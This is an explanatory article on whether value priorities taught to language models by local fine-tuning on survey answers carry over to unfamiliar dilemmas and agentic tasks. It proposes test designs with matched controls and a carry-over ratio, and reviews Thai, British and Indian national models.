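# Whether locally tuned value priorities carry into unfamiliar dilemmas and agentic decisions

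## What does it mean for a local value priority to carry over?

Developers in many countries now adapt foreign companies' large language models by training them further on local text, and some hope the adapted models will rank values as local people do. Suppose a developer trains such a model on a country's answers to a values survey, and the model then answers, as most people there would, that family duty outranks personal freedom. A company installs it as an office assistant with access to staff email. A 24-year-old employee has told a colleague in a private message that she plans to take a job abroad. Her father writes to the office to ask whether she is planning to leave. The assistant can forward her message to him, decline, or ask her first.

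The survey contained nothing about e-mail or employers. If the ranking that the model learned from it also shifts the assistant's choice in the intended direction, the priority has carried over. If the assistant does what the *base model*, the model before local training, would have done, it has fallen back on its defaults, the choices the base model makes when nothing in the prompt or the tuning steers it. The adapted model is the *locally tuned model*. A *value priority* is which value a model favours when two conflict, and the term implies nothing about feelings or motives inside the model. *Familiar items* are questions of the same kind as those in the local training data. The father's request is an *unfamiliar item* because the local data held no task of that kind.

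### How developers adapt a model

Developers start from someone else's model mainly because it costs less than training their own. Drayson (2026), in *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, cites 39.3 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised chip) for training Meta's Llama 3.1 models. His own adaptation of an existing model for Britain took about 74 GPU-hours, or a little over nine hours on eight chips. The Carnegie Endowment, an American policy institute, counted 35 models that Southeast Asian developers released for the region between 2020 and 2024, mostly by adapting existing ones. The institute sees a paradox in this, because the same developers want to escape the biases of the models they start from.

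A model's first training is *pretraining*. The developer runs a very large body of text through the model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to each next token (a word or part of a word). The result is a raw pretrained model, which continues a text but does not reliably follow requests. *Instruction training* turns it into an assistant. Its usual first step is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the developer supplies prompts with target answers. For a prompt x and a target answer made of tokens y₁ to y_T, training reduces the quantity

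loss = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_(t−1)),

which is small when the model gives a high probability to every token of the target. If the prompt is a survey question and the target is "agree strongly", training makes those words likelier after that question. The formula contains no term for family duty. It leaves open what happens to the model's output on other prompts, and carry-over depends entirely on that side effect.

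Fine-tuning can change every weight in the model, but many projects use *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, which trains far fewer numbers. The developer freezes an original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is scaled and added to W, giving W′ = W + (α/r)BA. The rank r limits how complex this correction can be, and α scales it. For a matrix of 4,096 rows and columns, a rank of 16 means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Although the original weights stay the same, the correction can still change the model's behaviour a good deal.

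The starting model also matters, because the developer inherits its existing tendencies. A raw pretrained model has the tendencies it learned from its training text, and an instruction-trained model also has the manners and refusals that its first developer taught it.

### What the surveys measure

Researchers often use the World Values Survey (WVS) to give a model local values or to check for them. The survey has run for more than 40 years and has data from over 120 countries, on subjects that include family, religion, politics and migration (World Values Survey, 2025). Its eighth wave began in January 2024. *Family policy from a global perspective* gives the wording of one item as "Adult children have the duty to provide long-term care for their parents". Respondents answer on a five-point scale from strong agreement to strong disagreement.

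Countries differ widely on it. About 92 percent of 1,200 respondents in Vietnam agreed or agreed strongly, according to IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024), an entry in a public catalogue of survey data. The share was about 32 percent in Australia, according to IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023), and about 48 percent in Germany, also according to IHSN. These percentages come from raw counts of respondents, not population estimates, but the 60-point gap between Vietnam and Australia is far too large for that to matter much here. A model that gives everyone the same answer will be out of line with public opinion in at least one of these countries.

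The WVS item concerns one specific duty. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz works at a more general level. Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, distinguishes ten values by the goal that each expresses:

- self-direction (independent thought and action)
- stimulation (novelty and challenge)
- hedonism (pleasure)
- achievement (success by social standards)
- power (status and control over people or resources)
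- security (safety and stability)
- conformity (restraint of impulses that would upset others or break social expectations)
- tradition (respect for inherited custom and religion)
- benevolence (the welfare of people close to oneself)
- universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature)

The Portrait Values Questionnaire is one way to measure value priorities. Respondents read short descriptions of a person, such as a man who prefers traditional ways and keeps up the customs he has learned, and mark how much they resemble him. Carepatron's *Portrait Values Questionnaire (40-item ver)* offers six answers, from "Not at all like me" to "Very much like me".

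Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. Self-direction is opposite conformity and tradition, which is roughly the conflict between the daughter's freedom and her father's claim on her. He holds that each person ranks the values by priority, and that this ranking distinguishes one person from another. He also holds that values "transcend specific actions and situations", whereas attitudes and norms usually concern a particular act or object. By that standard, a model that has learned to agree with the WVS item on parents, but whose other choices have not changed, has acquired something closer to an attitude than to a value.

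In people, general value rankings correlate with answers to specific questions. Schwartz examined more than 35,000 respondents to the European Social Survey of 2002–3 who had completed a values scale and said whether gay people should be free to live as they wish. Respondents who put more weight on tradition and conformity agreed less, while those who put more weight on hedonism and universalism agreed more. This is a correlation between two sets of survey answers, so it doesn't show that values produce conduct. It also doesn't establish anything about language models, because training may leave a model's answers to one questionnaire with little connection to anything else.

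### Opinion, judgment and action

The model can face the office case in three forms, and a model that applies the priority in one may not apply it in the next. The first is a *stated opinion*, which answers a general question such as whether family duty matters more than personal freedom. The question names both values, so the model only has to rank them. The second is a *judgment* on a described case, where a user tells the story of the father and the daughter and asks what the assistant ought to do. Here the values are implicit in the details, and there are other considerations, such as the privacy of correspondence and the employer's duties to its staff.

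An *action* is what the assistant does when the father's e-mail arrives. Nobody asks it about values. It has a task, a mailbox and perhaps a company policy in its instructions, and it may take several steps (searching the mailbox, opening the message, drafting a reply) before it faces a choice that depends on the conflict. This is an *agentic task*, in which a model takes a series of actions and often uses software tools. A *value-action gap* is a mismatch between the values a model states and the actions it chooses. A later section covers the evidence for it.

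A developer also can't determine the right action from the survey alone. People who strongly favour family duty may still think an office should not pass on a private letter. An assistant that refuses the father might therefore have kept the local priority and weighed it against confidentiality, as local people would. To know which direction was intended, somebody has to ask people in the country about similar cases.

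### Four possible outcomes

Suppose a base model favors family duty over personal freedom in 10 of 100 office cases where the two conflict, while a panel of local people does so in 60. Suppose also that, after tuning, the model gives the local answer to familiar survey questions far more often than it did before.

*Carry-over* means that the tuned model's choices in the office cases have moved towards the panel's, so that it sides with the family in, say, 55 of them. *Fallback* means that it still sides with the family in about 10, although its survey answers have changed. *Partial carry-over* covers results in between. For example, the model might side with the family in only 25 cases, follow the panel in cases about marriage but not in cases about work, or change its judgments but not its actions.

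The last possibility is a *shift in an unintended direction*. The model might side with the family in only 3 cases, fewer than before the tuning. It might also have learned something broader than its developers intended, such as deference to anyone in authority, and start forwarding private messages to managers as well as fathers. This second error can occur together with carry-over, and a test with only family cases would miss it.

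Each label describes a result on a particular set of items, so the same model may show carry-over in its judgments and fallback in its actions. All four labels apply only if the tuning changed the model's answers on familiar items. That is not a safe assumption, because researchers have found that models built in India do not match Indian opinion even on ordinary survey questions.

### Two national projects

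Thailand and the United Kingdom both have recent models of this kind, with published accounts of the data and tests. *Typhoon-S* (Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai, 2026) describes a Thai assistant built from Qwen3-8B-Base, a raw pretrained model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The ThaiLLM project pretrained that model further to make ThaiLLM-8B, which is still a raw model, and the Typhoon team then gave it instruction training. *Typhoon-S* reports that the further pretraining used 64 billion tokens of Thai text. However, a copy of the model's description, *ThaiLLM-8B info*, lists a total of about 63 billion tokens, of which 24 billion come from an English web collection, so the amount of Thai text is probably well below 64 billion tokens.

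The instruction training is even less Thai. Supervised fine-tuning used 340,000 examples, of which 40,000 target the Thai language. Some of their prompts are translations of what English-speaking users had typed, and a larger Qwen model wrote the answers. The developers then used on-policy distillation, in which they trained the model to match the token probabilities of a stronger "teacher", also a Qwen model, partly on text the student had produced. Any defaults that the finished assistant shares with Qwen could thus have come from the base model, the written answers or the teacher.

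The Typhoon team tested conversation, instruction following, the mixing of Thai and English, general and Thai knowledge, mathematics, programming and tool use. The 8-billion-parameter assistant averaged 71.2 on a set of tests originally written in Thai plus a search task, compared with 66.7 for Alibaba's own instruction-trained Qwen3-8B. A second, smaller model, tuned from an instruction-trained Qwen model, looks up Thai statutes and answers legal questions. It was 78 percent accurate, compared with 75 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 with comparable tools. This legal task is agentic and has local content, but its answers were graded against reference answers. None of these benchmarks was designed to measure which of two values the model favours when they conflict.

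One of the team's results shows how narrowly the effects of training can carry over, though it concerns a skill rather than a value. After supervised fine-tuning alone, a Qwen3 model scored zero in both English and Thai on a test that required searching Wikipedia for answers, even though its training data included 100,000 examples of tool use. After distillation, it scored 15 percent in English and 9 percent in Thai.

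The British model, Jupiter-N, comes from the London company Locai Labs and is based on Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model that the American chipmaker NVIDIA had already trained to follow instructions. Drayson used LoRA with a rank of 16 to add Welsh, the ability to operate a computer through typed commands, and what he calls UK cultural alignment. Bangor University's *Reaching Across the Isles* (2025) describes a separate project, UK-LLM, which is also working towards a Welsh-speaking model based on Nemotron. According to DataCentreNews UK, Jupiter-N already runs Locai's assistant GB1, and a British government unit is testing the company's hardware for sensitive work.

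Unlike the Thai project, this one has training data meant to convey national norms. Locai Labs' *Jupiter N 120B* (2026), the model's public description, lists "UK cultural grounding" among the changes from Nemotron. The data come from CultureBank, a community-built collection of social norms and everyday practices. Drayson gave a Qwen model relevant entries from it, along with a questioner's background, and had it write advice in British English. The resulting examples, about 1,400 of them, make up 1.2 percent of the some 116,000 in the training mixture and an even smaller share of its text. More than a fifth of the mixture comes from Nemotron itself or from its earlier training, and Drayson included this material to preserve the model's existing abilities. He does not test whether it also preserves the base model's value defaults.

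Drayson's evaluation covers instruction following, school mathematics, command-line tasks, Welsh and safety. Accuracy on a Welsh science test rose from 54 to 72 percent, a difference of nine questions out of 50. The safety test, AgentHarm, comes closest to testing values, with 110 malicious tasks such as fraud and cyberattacks. The rate of harmful completion fell from 78.6 to 73.4 percent with the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off, and from 55.4 to 53.8 percent with it on. But refusing to commit fraud doesn't require a model to choose between two things that decent people care about, and British and American users would presumably want the same result. No benchmark tests the cultural training, even on familiar questions about British customs, and Drayson acknowledges that no human evaluation has validated it.

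He still offers the method as a template for any country that substitutes its own language and cultural sources. In Jupiter-N's training mixture, the British norms appear in written advice, while the 30,000 command-line examples come from mathematics, programming and software engineering. An assistant trained this way and given the father's e-mail would have to connect the norms to command-line work without having seen an example that did so.

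## How can a test tell carry-over from a return to the base model's defaults?

Suppose the developer of the office assistant tries it on 100 cases like the father's, and it sides with the family in 48. The developer can't tell from that number alone whether the survey priority carried over. The base model might have sided with the family in 47 of the same cases. The tuning might also have taught the model to give definite answers where it used to hedge, and some of those answers would happen to favour the family. To rule out these explanations, a tester has to compare the tuned model with other models and with local people, on both familiar and unfamiliar items.

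### The four-way comparison

Here the familiar items are survey questions the developer did not train on, and the unfamiliar items are office cases that set the same two values against each other. The tester collects answers to both sets from the base model, a matched control, the tuned model and local people.

The base model has to be the exact version that the developer tuned, whether raw or instruction-trained. A raw model may fail to answer many questions, and the test then has to rely mostly on the control.

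The *matched control* is a copy of the base model that receives the same number of training examples, in the same format and with the same settings, but without the changed values. One way to make it is to keep the survey questions and replace each local answer with the answer that the base model already gives. Random answers would be a worse choice, since they would teach the copy to answer at random. (*Survey-to-Behavior*, an experiment that a later section describes, also used a control.)

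The World Values Survey already provides local people's answers to the familiar items, but the tester has to recruit a local panel to get answers for the office cases.

The invented figures below give the share of answers that side with family duty.

| | Familiar items | Unfamiliar items |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Matched control | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Tuned model | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Local people | 0.75 | 0.66 |

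The control differs from the base model by 0.02 on familiar items and 0.01 on unfamiliar ones, which is the effect of training itself. The tuned model differs from the control by 0.30 and 0.06 respectively, which is the effect of the local answers. The tuned model is close to local people on familiar items (0.70 against 0.75) but still 0.18 short of them on unfamiliar ones.

How unfamiliar the second set is depends on who writes it. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) describes 600 short scenarios, spread evenly over three social domains, in which the model must choose between two options. The researchers built them from ten value markers in the WVS, so a model tuned on WVS answers would already have met the underlying issues, though not in scenario form. A good result would show that a priority carries from survey questions to stories about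 the same issues, but a task in an office mailbox differs much more from those questions than the stories do.

### Why the base model and local people must disagree

A test item can show carry-over only if the base model and local people tend to choose differently on it. Where they choose alike, a model that kept the local priority and a model that returned to the base model's defaults give the same answer. If the base model and the local majority agree on 70 of 100 cases, a tuned model that has returned completely to the defaults will still match the majority on those 70, and its developer could report 70 percent agreement with local values.

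The same point follows from a measure that Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, applied to four general-purpose models. They studied the effect of prompts, not of tuning, but the arithmetic suits both. Call the model's original answer B, its new answer R and the distribution of people's answers H, and let d be a distance between 0 and 1. Then

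size of shift = d(R, B)

movement towards people = d(B, H) − d(R, H).

If the original answer already matches what people say, d(B, H) is about zero, and the second quantity can only be zero or negative. A tester who reports only the size of the shift can also mistake a move away from people's answers for a success. When the team asked Alibaba's Qwen3-235B WVS questions in other languages without naming a country, its answers shifted by 0.128 on average from its English ones and ended up 0.034 further from those of the people interviewed in the same language.

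Items on which everyone agrees are still useful, but they belong in a separate score. If the tuned model starts forwarding private messages in cases where both the base model and local people would refuse, the tuning has done damage that only these items will reveal.

The tester should also use one set of runs to select the items and another to score them. A model's answers vary from run to run, so some apparent disagreements between the base model and local people are due to chance. On those items, a second run of the base model would seem to show movement towards local opinion without any training.

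### The carry-over ratio

One number can express how much of the tuning effect survives on unfamiliar items. The *carry-over ratio* is an illustration, not an established measure in the field:

carry-over ratio = (tuned − control on unfamiliar items) / (tuned − control on familiar items).

With the figures in the table,

(0.48 − 0.42) / (0.70 − 0.40) = 0.06 / 0.30 = 0.20.

The effect on unfamiliar items is a fifth of the effect on familiar ones. A ratio near 1 would mean the tuning worked equally well on both, a ratio near 0 would mean the model returned to the base model's defaults on unfamiliar items, and a negative ratio would mean its choices on those items moved in the wrong direction.

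The ratio can mislead when its denominator, the effect on familiar items, is small. Suppose the tuned model scores 0.43 against the control's 0.40 on familiar items, and 0.44 against 0.42 on unfamiliar ones. The ratio is 0.02/0.03, or 0.67, which looks like strong carry-over even though the tuning had little effect. It makes sense to require a minimum effect on familiar items before calculating the ratio.

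Ceilings also distort the ratio. If the control already sides with the family in 0.90 of the unfamiliar cases, the tuned model can gain at most 0.10 there. With a gain of 0.30 on familiar items, the ratio could not exceed 0.33. When familiar items leave little room to improve, the ratio is inflated instead. A higher ratio also doesn't always mean a closer match to local people. In the table, a ratio of 1 would put the tuned model at 0.72 on the unfamiliar items, above the local figure of 0.66.

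Noise is probably the most common problem. If each model answers 100 separate unfamiliar cases, the standard error of the 0.06 difference is

√(0.48 × 0.52/100 + 0.42 × 0.58/100) ≈ 0.07.

The 95 percent range for the difference then runs from about −0.08 to 0.20. Even if the familiar effect is treated as exact, the ratio could be anywhere from −0.26 to 0.66, which covers fallback, fairly strong carry-over and a shift in the wrong direction. With 1,000 cases, the ratio's range narrows to between 0.05 and 0.35. Comparing the two models case by case usually narrows it further, but repeated runs of the same case do not count as additional cases.

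An average can also obscure which cases the tuning affected. The same 0.06 would result if the tuning had worked fully (a gain of 0.30) on the fifth of the cases that concern marriage and not at all on the rest. A developer would want to know that before using the model in an office, where the tuning might have no effect.

### A shift in probability and a changed decision

A language model gives each possible answer a probability, and tuning can change that probability a lot without changing the decision. Suppose the probability of forwarding the daughter's message rises from 0.20 to 0.45. Under *greedy decoding*, where the software always takes the most probable option, the assistant still declines every time. A smaller rise, from 0.45 to 0.55, would reverse the decision in every run. Under *sampling*, where the software picks an option at random according to the probabilities, the rise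 from 0.20 to 0.45 would make the assistant forward the message in about 45 runs of 100 instead of 20.

The 600-scenario study measures the model's preference from token probabilities. This method can detect a weak effect that a count of decisions would miss, so it suits testing whether the tuning reaches unfamiliar items at all. It doesn't show whether the assistant will act differently. To find that out, the tester has to run the model with the office's decoding settings and count what it does. Rare actions matter too. If the probability of forwarding rises from 0.01 to 0.05, the usual decision stays the same, but an office with many such requests will see five times as many disclosures.

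The choice of decoding method can change a result by more than the differences between countries. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, gave 143 WVS questions to four small instruction-trained models, none tuned for this purpose, and measured the mean squared difference between their answers and people's average answers. On this measure, Americans and Britons differ by 0.009, and Germans and Iranians by 0.069. When a Mistral model reasoned before answering, it differed from Americans by 0.022 under sampling and by 0.188 under greedy decoding, which is more than twice the difference between Germans and Iranians.

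On this measure, all four models were closer to Americans under sampling. A different measure, which compares whole distributions of answers, sometimes reversed the result. On that measure, Meta's Llama 3 did worse under sampling (2.99) than under greedy decoding (1.71) when it gave scores without reasoning. A tester who picks the decoding method and the measure after seeing the results can therefore largely choose whether to find carry-over or fallback.

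### Other explanations for a changed answer

Tuning on thousands of survey questions teaches a model to follow the instruction to pick an option, and this alone can shift its measured priorities. Suppose the base model gives a usable answer to 60 of 100 cases and sides with the family in 24 of them, or 40 percent. The tuned model answers all 100 and sides with the family in 50. The share has risen by ten points, but the tuned model may have made the same choices on the original 60, with the whole increase coming from cases where the base model hedged or refused.

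Answer rates also differ among current models, though by less than in this example. In the experiments of Wedgwood and colleagues, the share of usable answers ranged from 79.0 percent, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash under one prompt, to 99.7 percent, for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 under another. Under the first of these prompts, Gemini also moved furthest towards people of any model (0.075), just ahead of GPT-5.4 (0.073), which answered 96.7 percent of the questions. A matched control learns the same answering habit as the tuned model, so comparing the two removes most of this effect. The tester should still publish the answer rates and repeat the comparison on cases that both models answered.

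Asking local people which of two models' replies they prefer is weak evidence of carry-over, because people often choose a reply for reasons unrelated to values. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examined the reasons users gave for their preferences in 775 conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11.4 percent of the explanations mentioned agreement with the user's values, while 55.7 percent mentioned helpfulness. People could prefer a tuned model merely because it writes better in the local language.

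Changing the prompt language alone can shift a model's answers. In the same experiments by Wedgwood and colleagues, asking in a country's language without naming the country shifted the four models' answers by 0.105 to 0.137 from their English answers. For three of the four models, the average shift was slightly away from the answers of people interviewed in that language. If a tester questions the base model in English and the tuned model in Thai, the difference between them will include this effect. The tester should give all the models the same items in the same language, and ideally repeat the test in a second language.

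GPT-5.4's answers barely moved towards people's (0.007) when the prompt said that the user came from a given country. When the prompt asked it to predict how a person from that country would answer, its average distance from people fell from 0.343 to 0.270. The model evidently had information about national opinion that it didn't use in its own answers. Accurate predictions about Egyptians are therefore weak evidence of what the model favours when nobody mentions Egypt. If the test prompts name the country, tuning may only have strengthened the link between the name and certain answers, and the effect could disappear in an office where the father's e-mail names no country. The main test should leave the name out. A second run with the name in the base model's prompt would show whether one sentence of prompt does as much as the tuning.

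**Option order and answer format.** If "agree strongly" always comes first in the training data, a model may learn to choose the first option. On new items that list the family's side first, this habit looks like carry-over. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, measured how much order matters in five large models that had no special tuning. They reversed the order of the options in 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, which draws on the WVS and Pew Research Center surveys. In a separate comparison, they asked for the text of the answer instead of its number. The resulting shifts were often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. The remedy is to present every item in both orders and average the results.

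Whether to offer a neutral option is harder to decide. The scenarios built from WVS markers force a choice because models often give neutral or cautious replies to direct survey questions. Khan and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would rather save a person from one country or from another, for all pairs of 11 countries. It chose "no preference" every time when that option was available, but produced a ranking of nationalities when it wasn't. The office assistant can ask the daughter first, which may be both its default and the local choice, and a test that only lets it forward or decline would leave that out. Forced choices are useful for detecting a weak lean, but the results should not be treated as a prediction of what the assistant would do.

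A model trained on the WVS and tested on GlobalOpinionQA may be tested on some of its training questions. An exact text search will not always catch this overlap. For example, CultureLLM, one of the data sets that Yao and colleagues used for tuning, contains reworded WVS questions. To prevent leaks, a tester can keep all versions of a question together, in either the training set or the test set. The base model's pretraining data may also have included survey questions and results. The control had the same pretraining, so subtracting its score should remove much of the effect.

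### Can survey answers stand in for local people's choices?

The available evidence is against inferring from the survey what local people would choose on the unfamiliar items, even though this would save a developer the cost of a panel. None of that evidence comes from comparing a released national model with its base.

Khan and colleagues tested whether a country's position on some cultural dimensions predicts its position on others. They used a 24-question survey based on Geert Hofstede's work, which scores countries on six dimensions: power distance (acceptance of hierarchy), individualism, masculinity, uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence. They divided 65 countries among five models, 13 to each, and prompted each model to answer as a typical person from each of its countries. They then used an algorithm to group countries with similar scores, first on all six dimensions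 and then on every smaller subset. They compared each subset's grouping with the full one using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when the groupings are identical and about 0 when they match no better than chance.

Groupings based on only one or two of the six dimensions matched the full grouping at close to chance. The match rose above 0.8 once most of the others were included. Part of that rise is built into the method, because a grouping that uses five of the six dimensions shares most of its data with the full one. Each country's answers also came from a single model, so differences between models are mixed with differences between countries. The models may not have portrayed the countries well either. In a separate test with 15 countries, prompted models were 6.14 times as far from people as people in different countries were from one another. With an optimised prompt, they were still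 1.94 times as far.

The human data showed the same pattern, which is the more useful result. Even among real countries, a country's position on one or two dimensions does little to predict its position on the rest. If a survey shows that people in a country put family duty first, a developer can't deduce how they weigh rules against discretion at work, for example. The intended direction on a new kind of item therefore needs its own measurement. The study doesn't show that tuning fails to carry over, because it involved no tuning and compared different priorities rather than the same priority in new cases.

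Libovický found a related problem in models' answers. People's answers to different questions are correlated. For example, those who want religion to play a larger role in society may also be more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. He calculated these correlations across survey respondents and across repeated runs of each model, then measured the distance between the two patterns. The distance between human populations ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. It was 1.62 for the Mistral model in the set-up where its average answers were closest to those of Americans. A model can thus match a country's answers question by question without reproducing how its people's answers correlate, so a match on familiar items is weak grounds for expecting one elsewhere.

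The most direct evidence about people comes from Re³Culture, a data set that Yao and colleagues collected from 924 participants in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Each participant completed a 21-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which gives a score for each of Schwartz's ten values. Participants then chose realistic questions they considered culturally important and distinctive, on subjects such as family, work and religion. For each question, they ranked the values that mattered, wrote a response and listed responses to avoid. They did this once for what their community expects and once for what they personally believe. The data set contains 6,402 records of these judgments.

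The team then tested whether a participant's questionnaire answers could predict which of two values that person would put first in a situation. The predictions were correct about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The method could have lowered this figure, because GPT-5.4 introduced errors when it assigned participants' chosen values to Schwartz's ten categories, and because the predictions were about individuals, whereas a country's average may be more stable. Still, three points above chance is very little for a questionnaire meant to measure general priorities.

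Priorities also changed with the subject. Across the four cultures, conformity outweighed self-direction in questions about law, rights and justice (0.201 against 0.153), but self-direction outweighed conformity in questions about personal life choices (0.361 against 0.115). The daughter's plan to work abroad is a life choice, and handling staff e-mail is closer to a matter of rules, so a model that ranked the two values the same way in both cases would depart from local judgment in at least one.

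In Re³Culture, Yao and colleagues prompted commercial models to play a member of a culture. The models' answers to the Hofstede questionnaire moved closer to the community's, but their value priorities on open-ended situated questions did not consistently do so. Tuning may have different effects from role-play prompts, but a developer would see the same pattern if a tuned model had fallen back on the base model's defaults.

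Differences in Schwartz values between demographic groups within a culture (0.306 on average) were nearly as large as differences between cultures (0.354), so a panel of young city-dwellers could set the wrong target for the whole culture. People's own values also differed from what they thought their community expected, and the prompted models mostly resembled those perceived expectations. A developer who trains on personal survey answers should therefore ask panel members for their own judgments rather than what they think their community expects.

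A matching choice also doesn't prove a matching priority. One participant in Singapore wanted to hold media companies responsible for misinformation for the sake of accuracy, while one in China wanted the same for the sake of social order. In another check, a language model judged 95.3 percent of the written responses to be consistent with their author's ranking of values. After the researchers swapped the top two values in each ranking, it still accepted 84.5 percent. A single response often fits more than one ranking, so a tester needs many cases in which the two values favor different choices.

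Yao and colleagues also trained 22 LoRA adapters on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, using up to six sources of cultural data for each of the four countries. Even with role-play prompts, the general, regional and tuned models were all further from each community's Schwartz profile than random samples of its own members were. However, they list neither an untuned Qwen3.5-27B nor a matched control among the models, so the comparison can't isolate what the tuning changed. One of the six training sources, CAReDiO, also contributed to the pool of situated questions, so the adapters trained on it may have seen some test questions already. An adapter trained only on WVS answers would be a better candidate for testing carry-over, if an untuned copy and a control answered the same situated questions.

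## Do locally built models hold local values on familiar questions?

A developer has to check ordinary opinion questions first. If a model's answers to them have not changed, it shows no local priority that could carry over to the father's e-mail. The fullest check of released national models comes from India, and its result is mostly negative. Experiments that train models directly on survey answers have had more success, but they tested the models on other questions from the same survey.

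### Six Indian models

*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) compares six "Indic" models, built for Indian users, with six global ones. The Indic models are Sarvam-M (24 billion parameters), Krutrim-2 (12 billion), Nanda (10 billion), Aryabhatta (8 billion), and Airavata and Gajendra (7 billion each). The global models are Mistral 3.1, Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Gemma, Aya and GPT-4o.

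Four of the Indic models are based on global models that are also in the study. Sarvam-M comes from Mistral 3.1, Aryabhatta from Gemma, and both Airavata and Gajendra from Llama 2. These pairs are the most useful part of the study for this question because they show what changed after regional training.

The pairing is imperfect, though. Developers of Indic models often start from a raw pretrained model, but the team compared each one with the instruction-trained version of its base, because the tests require a model that follows instructions. A difference within a pair can therefore come from the Indian data or from differences in instruction training, and the team had no matched control to separate the two.

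The team asked the questions in up to four ways. The default was plain English. In the second version, they told the model that it was an average person in India. In the third, they put the question in Hindi but kept the instructions in English, and in the fourth, they put everything in Hindi. They used the all-Hindi version only for the opinion questions because most of the models followed Hindi instructions poorly.

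### Opinions about values

One test placed each model on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which combines answers to ten WVS questions into two scales. One scale runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values. India lies towards the traditional and survival ends. The team collected 100 answers to each question from each model, and no model fell in India's quarter of the map under any prompt.

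They also compared each model's distance from India with that of the United States. With default prompts, the average American was closer to Indian values than any of the Indic models. Sarvam-M came closest of these models, and under some of the other prompts it was closer to India than the United States is, but its base model, Mistral 3.1, was closer still.

The other test of values used 94 questions from GlobalOpinionQA on which Indian and American opinion diverge. For each question, the team read off the probability that a model gave to each answer and compared the result with the percentages in each country:

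similarity = 1 − Jensen–Shannon distance

tilt = similarity to India − similarity to the United States.

The Jensen–Shannon distance is 0 when two sets of percentages are identical and grows as they diverge. A negative tilt means the model is closer to American opinion. The team left GPT-4o out of this test because they could not obtain its probabilities.

On a question about military rule, 53 percent of respondents in India called it a very or somewhat good way to govern the country, and 17 percent called it very bad. In the United States, 63 percent called it very bad. Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98 percent, which is closer to American opinion but far more lopsided than opinion in either country.

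The table shows each base model's score, then the score of the Indic model built on it, all with default prompts. The last two columns give accuracy on questions about Indian customs and etiquette.

| Base model → Indic model | Similarity to Indian opinion | Similarity to American opinion | Indian customs | Indian etiquette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3.1 → Sarvam-M | 0.33 → 0.44 | 0.43 → 0.55 | 0.81 → 0.79 | 0.61 → 0.35 |
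| Gemma → Aryabhatta | 0.23 → 0.59 | 0.34 → 0.57 | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.48 → 0.38 |
| Llama 2 → Airavata | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.51 → 0.59 | 0.57 → 0.52 | 0.36 → 0.36 |
| Llama 2 → Gajendra | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.51 → 0.61 | 0.57 → 0.45 | 0.36 → 0.37 |

Similarity to Indian opinion rose in all four pairs, but similarity to American opinion rose as well. Sarvam-M gained 0.11 on India and 0.12 on the United States, so its tilt barely changed. The other three moved towards India relative to their base models. Aryabhatta's tilt went from −0.11 to 0.02, Airavata's from −0.04 to −0.01, and Gajendra's from −0.04 to zero. Agarwal and colleagues count a neutral result as a failure for a model built to serve one country. For carry-over, however, the change from the base model also matters, and it was small for Airavata and Gajendra and substantial for Aryabhatta.

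Even that change may have little to do with Indian values. A model that spreads its probability across several answers will be closer to most real publics than one that puts nearly all of it on one answer. Suppose a model had no view on military rule and gave the same probability to all five responses to that question, one of which is a refusal. Its similarity would be about 0.86 to Indian opinion and 0.54 to American opinion (using base-2 logarithms), because Indians' answers are more evenly spread. If regional training made the models less certain, that could explain much of the apparent movement towards India.

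The study did not include the exact base model for either Krutrim-2 or Nanda. Both models were closer to the United States than to India. Krutrim-2 had a similarity of 0.46 to the United States and 0.35 to India, and Nanda had 0.61 and 0.54.

The team also divided each tilt by the largest tilt possible on that question, because a model can't favour either country by much when the two nearly agree. On this scale from −1 to 1, Sarvam-M leaned towards American opinion by 0.22. No Indic model leaned significantly towards India with default prompts.

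Prompts didn't help much. Telling the model that it was Indian changed the average result for Indic models by 0.02 on the same scale, and asking entirely in Hindi changed it by 0.06. On the cultural map, the Indian identity prompt brought global models about 20 percent closer to India but Indic models only about 6 percent closer. Hindi questions brought the Indic models 18 percent closer, but by moving them towards the United States, which lies in the same direction. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) tested 21 models in five countries and found a clearer language effect, with some models giving more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi.

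### Customs and etiquette

A model could know a lot about Indian life without sharing Indian opinions. The team tested this knowledge with CulturalBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about customs, checked by people from each culture. They used 46 questions on India and 20 on the United States. All the models, including the Indic ones, scored higher on the American questions.

Regional training lowered accuracy on the Indian questions in three of the four pairs. Gajendra lost the most, 12 points. Agarwal and colleagues report that all four changes are statistically significant, but they asked each question 120 times and appear to have counted the repetitions as separate observations. With 46 questions, Sarvam-M's two-point fall amounts to about one question, and Aryabhatta's gain is hardly larger. It is safer to conclude that regional training added no clear knowledge of Indian customs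 and that Gajendra probably lost some.

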